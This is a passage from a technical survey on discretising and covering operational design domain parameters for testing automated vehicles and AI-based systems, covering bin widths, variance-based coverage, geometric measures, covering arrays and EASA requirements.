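*Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) divides visibility into five bins: below 50 metres, 50–100, 100–200, 200–1,000 and above 1,000. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s, detects a stationary obstacle as soon as visibility allows, reacts within one second and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 20 + 20²/12 = 53.3 metres to stop. If it passes a test at 75 metres visibility, the 50–100 metre bin counts as covered, even though the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 52 metres.

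Moving the edge of the bin from 50 to 54 metres solves the problem at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the vehicle needs 105 metres. On a grid of speed against visibility, the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is a curve, so some rectangular cells contain both. If each parameter has n bins, a steadily rising curve can pass through up to 2n − 1 of the n² cells. That is 19 cells out of 100 with ten bins per parameter, and 39 out of 400 with twenty. Narrower bins reduce the share of cells that are mixed but increase their number.

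Fine bins also require a great deal of computing. In the earlier grid of ten parameters and 9.8 million combinations, halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of combinations by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to ten billion. At one second of computing per test, the total time rises from 113 days to 317 years. Halving the bins of only the three most influential parameters multiplies the number of combinations by eight, which takes about two and a half years on one machine and less than a day on a thousand. A team can rarely run enough tests to use fine bins everywhere, so it has to decide where they matter most.

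### Equal intervals, thresholds and criticality

Equal intervals are the easiest to define and reproduce, and they need no knowledge of the system. Because they use no such knowledge, they do not reflect that the effect of one more metre per second depends on how fast the vehicle is already going.

Engineering thresholds place bin edges where something is known to change, such as the freezing point of water or the speed at which a function switches on. A test at 3 °C covers a bin from −5 to 5 °C without any ice on the road, whereas an edge at 0 °C requires a test on each side. Thresholds work well for known changes, but a learned component may change its behaviour at a value that nobody chose. Kaiser and colleagues add that the transition between two classes is often what provokes a safety-critical reaction, so some tests have to cross bin edges, just as they cross the boundaries between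 micro-ODDs.

Stefani and colleagues propose setting widths by criticality, with finer bins where a parameter has more influence on safety. This requires a measure of criticality, stated in advance. For speed, one candidate is stopping distance. The table divides speeds from 0 to 32.4 m/s into six bins, first with equal widths and then so that stopping distance grows by 20 metres in each bin, using the same reaction time and braking as before:

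| Bin | Equal widths (m/s) | Growth in stopping distance | Widths set by stopping distance (m/s) | Growth in stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–5.4 | 8 m | 0–10.6 | 20 m |
| 2 | 5.4–10.8 | 13 m | 10.6–16.7 | 20 m |
| 3 | 10.8–16.2 | 18 m | 16.7–21.5 | 20 m |
| 4 | 16.2–21.6 | 22 m | 21.5–25.6 | 20 m |
| 5 | 21.6–27.0 | 27 m | 25.6–29.2 | 20 m |
| 6 | 27.0–32.4 | 32 m | 29.2–32.4 | 20 m |

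Both divisions have six bins, so the number of combinations is the same, but setting widths by stopping distance gives finer bins at high speed. However, it also gives a wide first bin, from standstill to 38 km/h. A criticality measure such as stopping distance helps only with the hazards it describes. If the vehicle tends to roll backwards when it starts on a hill, one test at 20 km/h would cover the first bin and miss the fault.

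Criticality can also vary less obviously along a parameter. For collision avoidance, Stefani and colleagues suggest that the time left before two aircraft are closest might need finer bins where the pilot can still react, because advice given a fraction of a second before impact is of little use. But their case study uses bins of constant width, so it provides no evidence on how well criticality-based widths work.

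### Splitting bins where results change

Instead of fixing all the widths in advance, a team can start with wide bins and split those in which the test results vary. One workable procedure for d parameters is:

1. Start with a coarse grid whose edges lie on known thresholds. Choose a minimum width for each parameter, such as the accuracy with which the sensors measure it, a tolerance for differences in safety margin, and a maximum number of tests.
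2. In each cell, run one test at the centre. Then, for each parameter, run one test at either end of its bin, with the other parameters at the centre. This takes 2d + 1 tests.
3. Leave the cell whole if all its tests have the same outcome and their safety margins differ by no more than the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, find the parameter whose two end tests differ most, among those whose halves would not be narrower than the minimum. Halve its bin and return to step 2 for both halves.
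5. Stop when no cell needs splitting or can be split further, or when the team has used up its tests. Treat cells that still have mixed results as failures, and report cells left unfinished as untested.

For the vehicle at 20 m/s, suppose visibility ranges from 40 to 200 metres and the minimum bin width is five metres. If tests are judged only by pass or fail, the procedure splits the range at 120, 80, 60, 50 and 55 metres. After 13 tests, it ends with six bins and shows that the outcome changes between 50 and 55 metres. Equal five-metre divisions would have produced 32 bins.

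The procedure can split a bin only where test results differ. If the vehicle also failed between 85 and 95 metres, perhaps because one sensor hands over to another there, the tests at 80, 100 and 120 metres would all pass and the bin would stay whole. Comparing safety margins would not reveal this region if the failure is abrupt. A later section calculates how likely a test is to miss a small failure region. Random variation between runs of the same test can also cause a needless split, so the team should repeat the test before splitting.

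The starting grid also has to be very coarse. With ten parameters, each cell takes 21 tests, so a grid with two bins per parameter needs about 21,500 tests before any cell is split, and one with five bins per parameter needs about 205 million.

Because the splits follow the system's results, they may no longer fit after an update. In *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024) want coverage methods to be independent of any particular system or version, so that the figures stay comparable. A team can keep its figures comparable and still use the splits by reporting coverage on a fixed grid and listing the splits as additional tests.

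### Categories without a natural order

Road type is a category, so it has no numeric scale to divide. The simplest approach is to give each road type its own bin. Kaiser and colleagues do this by listing the permitted values as a set. Numbering motorways 1, country roads 2 and city streets 3 makes the data easier to process, but country roads aren't halfway between the other two, so averaging or interpolating these codes is meaningless. To refine a category, the team has to find a real distinction within it, such as city streets with and without tram tracks.

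Some categorical parameters can be usefully replaced with numerical ones. Stefani and colleagues give the example of replacing time of day with illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. Their method covers only parameters that engineers can put on a continuous or ordered scale, and leaves purely categorical ones to be handled separately.

Illuminance needs bins that grow by a constant factor. It ranges from roughly 0.1 lux under a full moon to 100,000 lux in direct sunlight, with street lighting at around 10 lux. Ten equal bins would put night, twilight and many overcast days in the first bin, while six bins that each span a factor of ten would separate them. Illuminance alone also leaves out information. A low sun can blind a camera, while an even grey sky with the same illuminance causes no trouble. Illuminance also doesn't capture rush-hour traffic or drunk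 pedestrians on a Saturday night. If these differences matter, sun angle and traffic need their own parameters.

A parameter can also be partly numerical. Kaiser and colleagues suggest measuring visibility up to 1,000 metres and using the single value "clear" above that.

Subdividing categories changes the coverage figure even if nobody runs another test. In a hypothetical region described by Kaiser and colleagues, motorways make up 25% of road length, country roads 40% and city streets 35%. Tests on motorways and country roads cover two of three road types, or 67%. If the team divides city streets into three types, the same tests cover two of five, or 40%. Coverage weighted by road length is 65% in both cases.

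### Adding discretisation uncertainty to coverage

Weighting by frequency does not solve the problem of coarse bins, because a single bin that contains the whole range reaches 100% coverage with one test. Weissensteiner and Stettinger, of the chipmaker Infineon, therefore report coverage together with a measure of how much conditions vary within each bin. In their example, one supplier claims complete coverage from coarse tests and another claims nearly complete coverage from much finer ones. Coverage alone would favour the first supplier, even though it knows less about its vehicle.

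Their measure starts from a standard division of variance:

V_total = W + B

V_total is the variance of a parameter in operation, W is the average variance within the bins, and B is the variance between the values chosen for testing. W is the part of V_total that the tests do not represent. For a parameter spread evenly from 0 to 1, V_total is 1/12, and with j equal bins W is 1/(12j²). Doubling the number of bins therefore cuts W to a quarter.

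The study proposes two acceptance criteria. The coverage criterion requires the total probability of the conditions that the tests represent to reach a threshold. One suggested value is 99.73%, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. Unlike a count of combinations, this measure of coverage reflects expected use. The variance criterion limits the variance within the part of the scenario space that each test represents. If the parameters are independent, their variances add up.

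Weissensteiner and Stettinger also combine the two criteria in an example formula:

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250x + 10)

where x is the residual risk from discretisation. At x = 0.02, the required coverage is 93.3%. It rises to 97.1% at x = 0.1 and falls towards 90% as x approaches zero. They chose the formula to illustrate the idea, and its numbers should not be used as limits. Testing 90% of operation very finely reveals nothing about the other 10%.

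In the paper's example with four parameters, each may contribute a quarter of the total allowed variance, x. For x = 0.02, that is 0.005 per parameter. If all four are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each needs five bins, which makes 625 tests. For x = 0.001, each needs 19 bins, which makes 130,321 tests.

The study applied the method to two scenarios at one intersection, using recorded traffic from the INTERACTION data set. In each scenario, another road user moved from a chosen starting position into a particular lane. Each had four parameters: speed, heading, sideways position in the lane, and the delay before the road user started moving. In the first scenario, heading and sideways position were strongly correlated, so the study modelled them together. Choosing test values from the recorded distributions, instead of assuming all values were equally likely, reduced the number of tests by 83.23%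 in the first scenario and 75.89% in the second.

The comparison kept the variance within bins the same, after weighting each bin by how often its conditions occur, but did not compare how many failures the two sets of tests would find. Weighting also makes it easy to neglect rare conditions. A bin that spans half of a parameter's range but contains only 0.1% of operation has a variance of about 0.02, assuming its values are evenly spread, and a weighted variance of only 0.00002. The average would hardly change if the team tested that half of the range just once. The sampling method can prevent this by setting a separate maximum variance for each bin.

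Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that variance is a weak measure of risk. It describes how far operating conditions lie from the tested ones, not how likely the vehicle is to fail in conditions between those tested. They also cite Mori and colleagues, who found that some ways of discretising parameters cannot support a safety argument for perception.

### Choosing scenarios by clustering

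The sampling method comes from Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*. It is based on k-means clustering, which places k test values where they represent the data best:

1. Choose k starting values.
2. Assign every recorded value to the nearest of them.
3. Move each test value to the average of the records assigned to it.
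4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test values stop moving.

This reduces W, the variance within clusters, although the result can depend on the starting values. The method then adapts the clusters until each is within a preset variance limit, which is stricter for clusters that contain more of the traffic. Each final test value counts towards coverage in proportion to the probability of its cluster. Weissensteiner and colleagues report that the method needs significantly fewer scenarios, which is consistent with the reductions in the 2024 study.

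The cluster average is a poor choice for finding failures at the limits of the ODD. If speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 30 m/s, five clusters give test values of 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 m/s. The vehicle needs 88 metres to stop from 27 m/s, the highest speed tested, but 105 metres from 30 m/s. The team should add tests at both ends of the range.

Stefani and colleagues object that the method ignores complex interactions between parameters and is still vulnerable to the rapid growth in combinations. The first objection is only partly right, because Weissensteiner and colleagues designed the sampling for several parameters at once, and the intersection study clustered heading and sideways position together. But clustering reflects only which conditions occur together in traffic, not which combinations make the system fail. A failure that requires both an unusual heading and an unusually long delay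 may fall in a large cluster whose average has neither.

### Measuring covered space without a grid

Geometric measures avoid bins by calculating how much of the ODD the tests span. Hirschle and colleagues compared several of them in *Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (2024). According to the summary by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), coverage measured with a convex hull does not increase when new tests fall inside the hull, coverage measured with spheres around the tests can exceed 100%, and a density estimate is more promising.

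Suppose two parameters each range from 0 to 1, and a team runs 20 tests, five at each of four points near the corners of the square they define: (0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.95), (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.95). The middle of the square has no tests.

| Measure | Reported coverage |
|---|---|
| Grid of 10 × 10 cells | 4% |
| Convex hull | 81% |
| Circles of radius 0.05, areas added | 16% |
| Circles of radius 0.15, areas added | 141% |
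| Circles of radius 0.15, overlaps counted once and cut off at the edge of the ODD | 14% |

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every test. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the tests. Only the outermost tests determine it, so the four points give a hull of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and a thousand more tests inside it would not change that figure. The hull also becomes hard to compute with many parameters. In the worst case, the work for N tests and d parameters grows roughly as N to the power d/2.

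*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* measured a similar error when it used hulls to describe an ODD. The study removed one region from the data for vertical collision avoidance and checked points inside that region. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method described earlier. For an artificial banana-shaped ODD, the hull's overlap with the true region was 0.338, compared with 0.775 for the kernels. For a ring, the overlaps were almost the same, at 0.898 and 0.892, but the hull's errors lay much farther from the true boundary because it filled in the hole.

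*Coverage Explorer* (2023) used several smaller hulls to guide test generation and found that they follow the data more closely than a single hull. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) uses an alpha shape for driving data. The shape depends on an adjustable parameter α. It consists of only the data points when α is zero and becomes the ordinary convex hull as α grows without limit. An engineer who uses an alpha shape has to justify the choice of α instead of a bin width.

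Another remedy is to report the largest gap alongside the hull. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) divides the space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closest to one sample, and reports the size of the largest cell and how much the cells vary in size. In the corner example, each of the four test positions has a cell covering a quarter of the space, so the cell sizes show the gap that the 81% figure misses.

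Measuring coverage with hyperspheres, the equivalent of circles in any number of dimensions, means assuming that a test represents everything within a chosen distance. A circle of radius 0.15 has an area of 0.071, so 20 of them add up to 1.41, or 141% of the square, wherever the tests are. This sum counts overlapping areas repeatedly and includes the parts of circles that extend beyond the ODD. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) avoids the double counting by calculating the combined volume of ellipsoids around the scenarios. Counting overlaps only once and excluding areas outside the ODD reduces coverage in the example to 14%. The result still depends on the radius, just as it depends on bin width for a grid.

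Spheres also fit badly into spaces with many dimensions. The largest circle inside a square fills 79% of it, but the largest ten-dimensional sphere inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25%. Even with a test at the centre of every cell, almost all of the space would lie outside the spheres unless the team enlarged them until they overlapped.

A kernel density estimate of the tests, built like the one for operating records, would show four peaks near the corners and almost nothing in the middle. Hirschle and colleagues found that a measure based on such an estimate showed promising scalability and could locate regions with little coverage. But the result again depends on the kernel width, and repeating a test at one point raises the density there without covering anything new.

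The grid is better for supporting a claim of completeness because it lists what nobody has tested. A density estimate is more useful for deciding where to test next, particularly when the grid has billions of cells and nearly all are empty.

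## Deciding how many parameters to test together

After choosing the bins, a team may still have far too many combinations to test. Ten parameters with five bins each give 9,765,625 combinations. Combinatorial testing only requires the tests to cover every combination of bins for each set of t parameters, where t is called the interaction strength and is usually 2 or 3. This takes far fewer tests, but it assumes that no failure depends on particular values of more than t parameters at once.

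### Building a covering array

A covering array of strength t is a table with one row per test and one column per parameter. For any t parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one test.

Suppose a driving function has four parameters with three values each: rain (none, light, heavy), light (day, dusk, night), traffic (empty, light, dense) and speed (low, medium, high). They have 81 combinations. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because rain and light alone have nine pairs of values. To build an array with exactly nine, number each parameter's values 0, 1 and 2, and then:

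1. Write one test for each of the nine pairs of rain and light.
2. Set traffic to the remainder when rain + light is divided by 3.
3. Set speed to the remainder when rain + 2 × light is divided by 3.

| Test | Rain | Light | Traffic | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Day | Empty | Low |
| 2 | None | Dusk | Light | High |
| 3 | None | Night | Dense | Medium |
| 4 | Light | Day | Light | Medium |
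| 5 | Light | Dusk | Dense | Low |
| 6 | Light | Night | Empty | High |
| 7 | Heavy | Day | Dense | High |
| 8 | Heavy | Dusk | Empty | Medium |
| 9 | Heavy | Night | Light | Low |

The suite covers all nine pairs of values for any two parameters, but only nine of the 27 combinations for any three. Heavy rain and night occur together only in test 9, at low speed, so no test covers high speed in heavy rain at night.

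The array also provides limited information about the cause of a failure. If only test 9 fails, and the system behaves the same way every time, no single value can be the cause, because each value in test 9 also occurs in two tests that passed. But its six pairs of values occur in no other test, so the team needs more tests to find out which pair or larger group of values caused the failure.

Parameters with only two values need even fewer tests. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six tests that covers every combination of values for each pair of ten on-off parameters. Testing all combinations of the ten would take 1,024 tests. The first test switches everything on. Each parameter is then on in exactly two of the other five tests, and no two parameters are on in the same two. Any two parameters are therefore both on in the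 first test, and the other five include tests where only the first is on, only the second is on, and both are off. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so six tests can cover at most ten parameters this way. With ten tests, the same method covers up to 126.

### Ten parameters with five values

| Parameters tested together (t) | Groups of t parameters | Joint values to cover | Tests needed, at least |
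|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 210 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Each minimum in the last column is the number of joint values in one group, as in the earlier example of splitting a system into parts.

With ten parameters, 25 tests are too few to cover every pair of values. Each pair would have to occur exactly once, so two tests could share at most one value. Each of the ten values in the first test would have to occur in four other tests. That would require 40 different tests, but only 24 remain. A similar argument rules out 125 tests for triples.

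Suppose the team covers all pairs with 40 tests. Any four parameters with five values each have 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and each test covers one of them, so the suite covers at most 40 of the 625, or 6.4%. For three parameters, the limit is 40 of 125, or 32%. If a failure requires one particular combination of four parameter values, and the team doesn't know which, a suite of this size will probably miss it.

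Failures that extend over several bins are easier to find. If the system fails only when each of the four parameters is in either of two particular bins out of its five, 16 of the 625 combinations fail, and 40 randomly chosen tests have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

### Fault studies of conventional software

The usual argument for testing only a few parameters together (a small t) comes from studies of ordinary software that predate modern deep learning. The classic reference is a 2004 paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann et al., 2020) cites it for the finding that many errors in spacecraft and medical software involved only one or two inputs.

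According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), analyses of fault reports from several software projects found that testing all pairs could detect over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study needed groups of six to find nearly all of them. Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021), in *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, give ranges for software applications:

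| Parameters tested together | Share of faults exposed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62–97% |
| 3 | 87–99% |
| 4 | 96–100% |

Even in conventional software, then, testing pairs can leave more than a third of the faults undetected.

The pattern makes sense for code that people write. A programmer's mistake often causes a failure only under a few explicit conditions, such as an empty list and a read-only file, and any test that meets those conditions will expose it. A neural network has no such conditions, and its output usually depends on all its inputs at once, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages. Madala and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet verified those percentages for autonomous vehicles.

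### Evidence from learned systems

To check directly which failures a smaller suite misses, someone must have run every combination on a learned system. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for four fairly small models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, it changed the image in five ways, such as blur or noise, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, with each change at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of the image, 20 of the question and 400 combinations of the two.

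Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered 540 and 658 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. They got between 26% and 29% of those questions wrong under at least one joint change, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests. Testing one channel at a time would have missed all of these failures.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 joint tests. For the covering arrays, they described each test by four parameters: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. They averaged the results over 64 arrays.

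| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found, across the four models |
|---|---|
| At random | 40–46% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 66–80% |

The arrays did better than chance but missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions. For every model, even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than testing the strongest changes first. But testing only the strongest changes also misses some vulnerable questions. For the two Qwen models, 14% and 11% of the questions that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength failed at least one other test among the 400.

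The study also shows that the meaning of "pairwise coverage" depends on the parameter list. If the team treats the 20 image versions as values of one parameter and the 20 text versions as values of another, covering every pair takes all 400 tests and finds every failure in the library. With four parameters, 25 tests are enough to claim pairwise coverage. A team that reports pairwise coverage therefore has to publish its parameters and bins as well.

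*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. They predicted a classifier's accuracy under three simultaneous disturbances from its accuracy under one and two. If the disturbances act independently, the separate accuracies can be multiplied, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three single disturbances give 0.504 under all three. Because disturbances often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the measured results.

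The experiments covered five tasks, including traffic sign recognition and object detection for driving. Each of the three disturbances had six levels, counting zero, which makes 216 combinations. Of these, 91 involve at most two disturbances and 125 involve all three. Over 90% of the accuracy estimates across all 216 combinations were within ten percentage points of the measured values. In the region where all three disturbances were strong, the largest error in average accuracy was about 11 points.

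The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Average accuracy changes fairly smoothly as disturbances are added, so results for pairs of disturbances predict a good deal about results for triples. Rare failures can be concentrated in a few combinations that hardly affect the average. A team can use an estimate that may be wrong by ten percentage points to find where performance is deteriorating, but not to support a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

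Neither study measures how many ODD parameters it takes to trigger a failure, so neither gives percentages comparable to those for software. Other research applies covering arrays to things other than ODD parameters. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), DeepCT covers combinations of neuron states, and CIT4DNN covers combinations in a compressed representation of the inputs. A high score on either would not show that a particular combination of ODD parameters, such as fog at night, had been tested.

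### Choosing t from dependencies

Madala and colleagues proposed choosing t by analysing which ODD elements depend on one another. Rain can leave puddles on the road, for instance, but neither affects the time of day. t is then the largest number of elements that depend on each other. For four types of weather, three road conditions and three times of day, they set t to 2, which reduces 36 combinations to 12.

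The risk in this method is that two conditions can be independent in the world and still cause a failure together. The weather doesn't influence whether a road's lane markings are worn, but a camera may lose the lane only when the markings are worn and the road is wet. Madala and colleagues partly allow for this by including indirect dependencies, such as weather that affects the vehicle's operation through its perception. The value of t should reflect how many conditions can combine inside the system, and missing a dependency makes it too small.

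The method was first applied to 12 ODD elements from ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a component malfunctioning. These elements have 169,554,739,200 combinations. Testing them in pairs required 266 operating environments, testing them in triples required 4,032, and testing them in groups of four required 55,075.

They then simulated a vehicle cutting in on a motorway ahead of a car with lane keeping and cruise control. Worn markings, road wetness and puddles had two values each, the number of other vehicles had five, and the car's starting position had 16. That makes 640 combinations. They ran each suite ten times, because the simulator placed some vehicles at random:

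| | All combinations | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 640 | 80 |
| Time per run of the suite | 225 minutes | 104 minutes |
| Collisions reported | 63 | 10 |
| Root causes found | 2 | 2 |

This experiment can't show whether testing pairs is enough, because none of its failures depended on a combination of parameters. The two root causes were the starting positions 800 and 1,000, which led to a collision whatever the other parameters were. Sixteen tests, one for each position, would have found both. The team had also switched off collision avoidance in both vehicles.

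### How constraints change the array

Removing impossible combinations can increase the number of tests a pairwise suite needs. For example, if the parameters are tunnel, rain and heavy traffic, each either yes or no, four tests cover every pair of values. If rain in the tunnel is then ruled out, the suite needs two dry tests in the tunnel, one with heavy traffic and one without. It also needs two rainy tests outside the tunnel, again one with heavy traffic and one without. None of these four tests covers a dry road outside the tunnel, so the team needs a fifth. The constraint cuts the valid combinations from eight to six and the pairs from 12 to 11, but raises the minimum number of tests from four to five.

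Constraints also make it much harder to find the smallest suite. For pairs of on-off parameters without constraints, a formula gives the minimum number of tests. Once some pairs are forbidden, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Most tools use quick heuristics, which Serra and colleagues note often build a suite without the constraints and then repair it to meet them. They propose an exact method based on integer programming and a faster heuristic that often finds an optimal suite too. Both methods use the fact that in small suites, each parameter tends to be on about as often as off.

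A smaller suite is worth this effort mainly when each test is expensive, for example when it takes a day on a test track. In simulation, a few extra tests cost little and may reveal something useful.

A constraint can also greatly reduce the full grid while barely reducing a pairwise suite. Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch modelled a child crossing at an intersection with ten parameters and 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy roads always show reflections removed 2,304 combinations, a fifth of the total, but only two of the 323 pairs of parameter values.

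### Finding missing pairs in image datasets

Gladisch and colleagues used PICT, an open-source tool that generates covering arrays, to find out how many tests the constrained intersection model needs:

| Parameters tested together | Joint values to cover | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |
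| 10 (every combination) | 9,216 | 9,216 |

Covering all pairs takes 21 tests, close to the minimum of 20 needed to test each of the five road conditions at each of the four times of day. This model is small enough that a team with a simulator could easily cover groups of four parameters, or run every combination.

Random selection covers most pairs early but needs many more tests to cover the last few. Random suites of 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and suites of 50 missed about three. Most suites of 100 tests covered every pair.

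The same team tested what happens when someone adds a parameter late. A model of roads and lanes with 15 parameters had about 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests covered every pair of parameter values. Adding road friction with four values quadrupled the combinations, but a newly generated suite still needed only 420 tests. If all the old tests had used normal friction, the team could keep them and add 63. If friction had varied at random in the old tests, the team usually needed no new ones. This is another reason to vary a seemingly harmless parameter instead of holding it at one value.

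They also measured pair coverage in two public driving datasets, treating each object class, such as "bus" or "tunnel", as present or absent in an image:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pairs | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

PICT needed 13 artificial tests to cover all the Cityscapes pairs, and the formula in Serra and colleagues gives a minimum of eight. A few designed tests can therefore cover more pairs than thousands of recorded images.

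Most of the gap in the training images is less serious than it looks, though, because three labels, including the one for the recording car, have the same value in every image. These labels account for about 195 of the 229 missing pairs, and some of those pairs may be impossible for a camera with a fixed position. A more useful finding is that the validation set contained no tunnels. The study did not run a detector on the images, so it does not show whether filling the gaps would reveal more failures.

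Diemert's CACTus framework applies combinatorial testing directly to the ODD. According to Stefani and colleagues, it combines covering arrays with expert judgement to produce a manageable set of scenarios, but doesn't measure how well those scenarios match the conditions expected in operation.

One image per pair is also weak evidence about a detector that fails only some of the time. Projection coverage, which Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proposed in 2018, requires a minimum number of examples for each combination of values of any k conditions, and a higher minimum for combinations that experts consider important. If a team wants 30 examples of every pair in the grid of ten parameters, it needs at least 25 × 30 = 750 tests.

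### Semi-concrete scenarios

A covering array specifies a bin for each continuous parameter, but someone still has to choose a value within that bin. Testers often choose one typical value per bin and reuse it in every test. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer and colleagues test an alternative, the semi-concrete scenario, which fixes categories such as vehicle type but leaves each continuous parameter as a range. The software draws a value from each range when it creates a test.

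They applied this to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The model had 31 parameters, with three sub-ranges for each continuous one. To measure how well the tests worked, they created 50 versions of the controller with random faults and counted how many each suite detected. They compared three ways of choosing values and repeated the random ones ten times:

| Values of continuous parameters | Scenarios for single values (t = 1) | Scenarios for pairs (t = 2) |
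|---|---|---|
| One expert-chosen value per sub-range | 7 | 80 |
| Random value within each sub-range | 7 | 80 |
| Random value from the whole range | 5 | 30 |

With pairwise coverage, random values within sub-ranges detected more faults than the expert-chosen values (p < 0.005, large effect). Both suites had 80 scenarios and covered the same pairs of sub-ranges, so the improvement came entirely from varying the values inside them. Randomizing the values is easy to adopt and requires no extra scenarios.

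Sampling from the whole range took only 30 scenarios, and the study found no significant difference between its results and those from the 80 scenarios with expert-chosen values. That is encouraging for a team with a small budget, but ten repetitions cannot prove that the two methods are equally good. At t = 1, whole-range sampling detected more faults than the expert-chosen values (p = 0.042).

Birkemeyer and colleagues also tried discarding irrelevant scenarios. If no object came into the sensor's view within ten seconds, the software drew new values, up to 50 times. This helped whole-range sampling at t = 1 (p = 0.03) but made little difference with pairs, perhaps because larger suites already contained enough relevant scenarios. The controller was conventional software with artificial faults, so the results may not carry over to a neural network.

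### Using a higher t for some parameters

A team can vary t across parameters. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering pairs or triples of the parameters that most influence the function, and adding tests at the lower and upper edges of each bin.

In the grid of ten parameters, 625 tests can cover every combination of values of the four most important parameters and, if the other six are arranged suitably, every pair of values for any two of the ten. Covering every combination for any four of the ten would take at least 625 tests and probably far more. Parameters whose total Sobol index is much larger than their first-order index are good candidates for the higher t, because most of their influence comes from interactions. Hazard analysis can add others. For example, if it describes a crash that requires a wet road, a low sun and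 worn markings, those three parameters need a t of at least 3.

The team should report coverage separately for each strength. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving, takes a weighted average of single-value and pair coverage. With equal weights, a suite that covers every value but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%, the same as a suite that covers 80% of the values and 80% of the pairs.

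### EASA: all pairs or every combination

EASA's *Concept Paper* lists an evaluation of the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" among the "anticipated means of compliance" for Objective LM-16. The objective itself is only to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. Objective IMP-12 has the same item for the finished component, after developers have moved the model to its target hardware. The paper describes itself as a first set of objectives and not as definitive guidance.

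Under this wording, covering a pair could mean looking at performance for every pair of parameters or for every pair of their bins, and EASA sets no bin widths here. The item concerns performance, and a single pass or fail does not give a failure rate, so one test per pair of bins would hardly be enough.

Two other items call for more than covering pairs of parameters. LM-16 also calls for coverage of the whole ODD when developers check the model's stability, meaning that small changes in input do not cause large changes in output. Objective DM-08 calls for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not specify that level.

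Stefani and colleagues interpret these requirements in two ways. *Coverage-Driven Verification* describes pairwise coverage, as anticipated by LM-16, as the completeness half of EASA's requirements and refers to their other paper for the method. In that paper, they accept coverage as sufficient only when the tests include every combination in the reduced space, which consists of the combinations left after the reduction. Covering every combination also covers every pair, so their method satisfies the pairwise item, at least in the sense of one test per pair of bins. Pairwise coverage alone can leave combinations untested, but it needs far fewer tests. Their collision-avoidance study varies three parameters, with 100, 60 and 32 bins. Before any constraints, 6,000 tests would cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 192,000.

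With three parameters and a fast simulator, testing every combination of bins is feasible, and it is the better target because it does not require assuming how many parameters together cause a failure. With ten parameters of five bins each, it takes 9.8 million tests, compared with a few dozen to cover every pair. A team in that position should agree with the authority on t, the number of parameters to test together, before testing begins. It should treat pairs as the minimum, because the pairwise arrays in Wan and Wang's experiment missed many failures.

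## Checking whether the reduction has hidden dangerous behaviour

Every reduction described so far depends on an assumption about the system, such as that a fixed parameter has little effect or that one test can represent its bin. Tests inside the reduced space can't check most of these assumptions, even at 100% coverage, because they leave out the conditions that would contradict them. The team therefore has to run some tests that the reduction was meant to make unnecessary, and the right tests depend on the kind of reduction:

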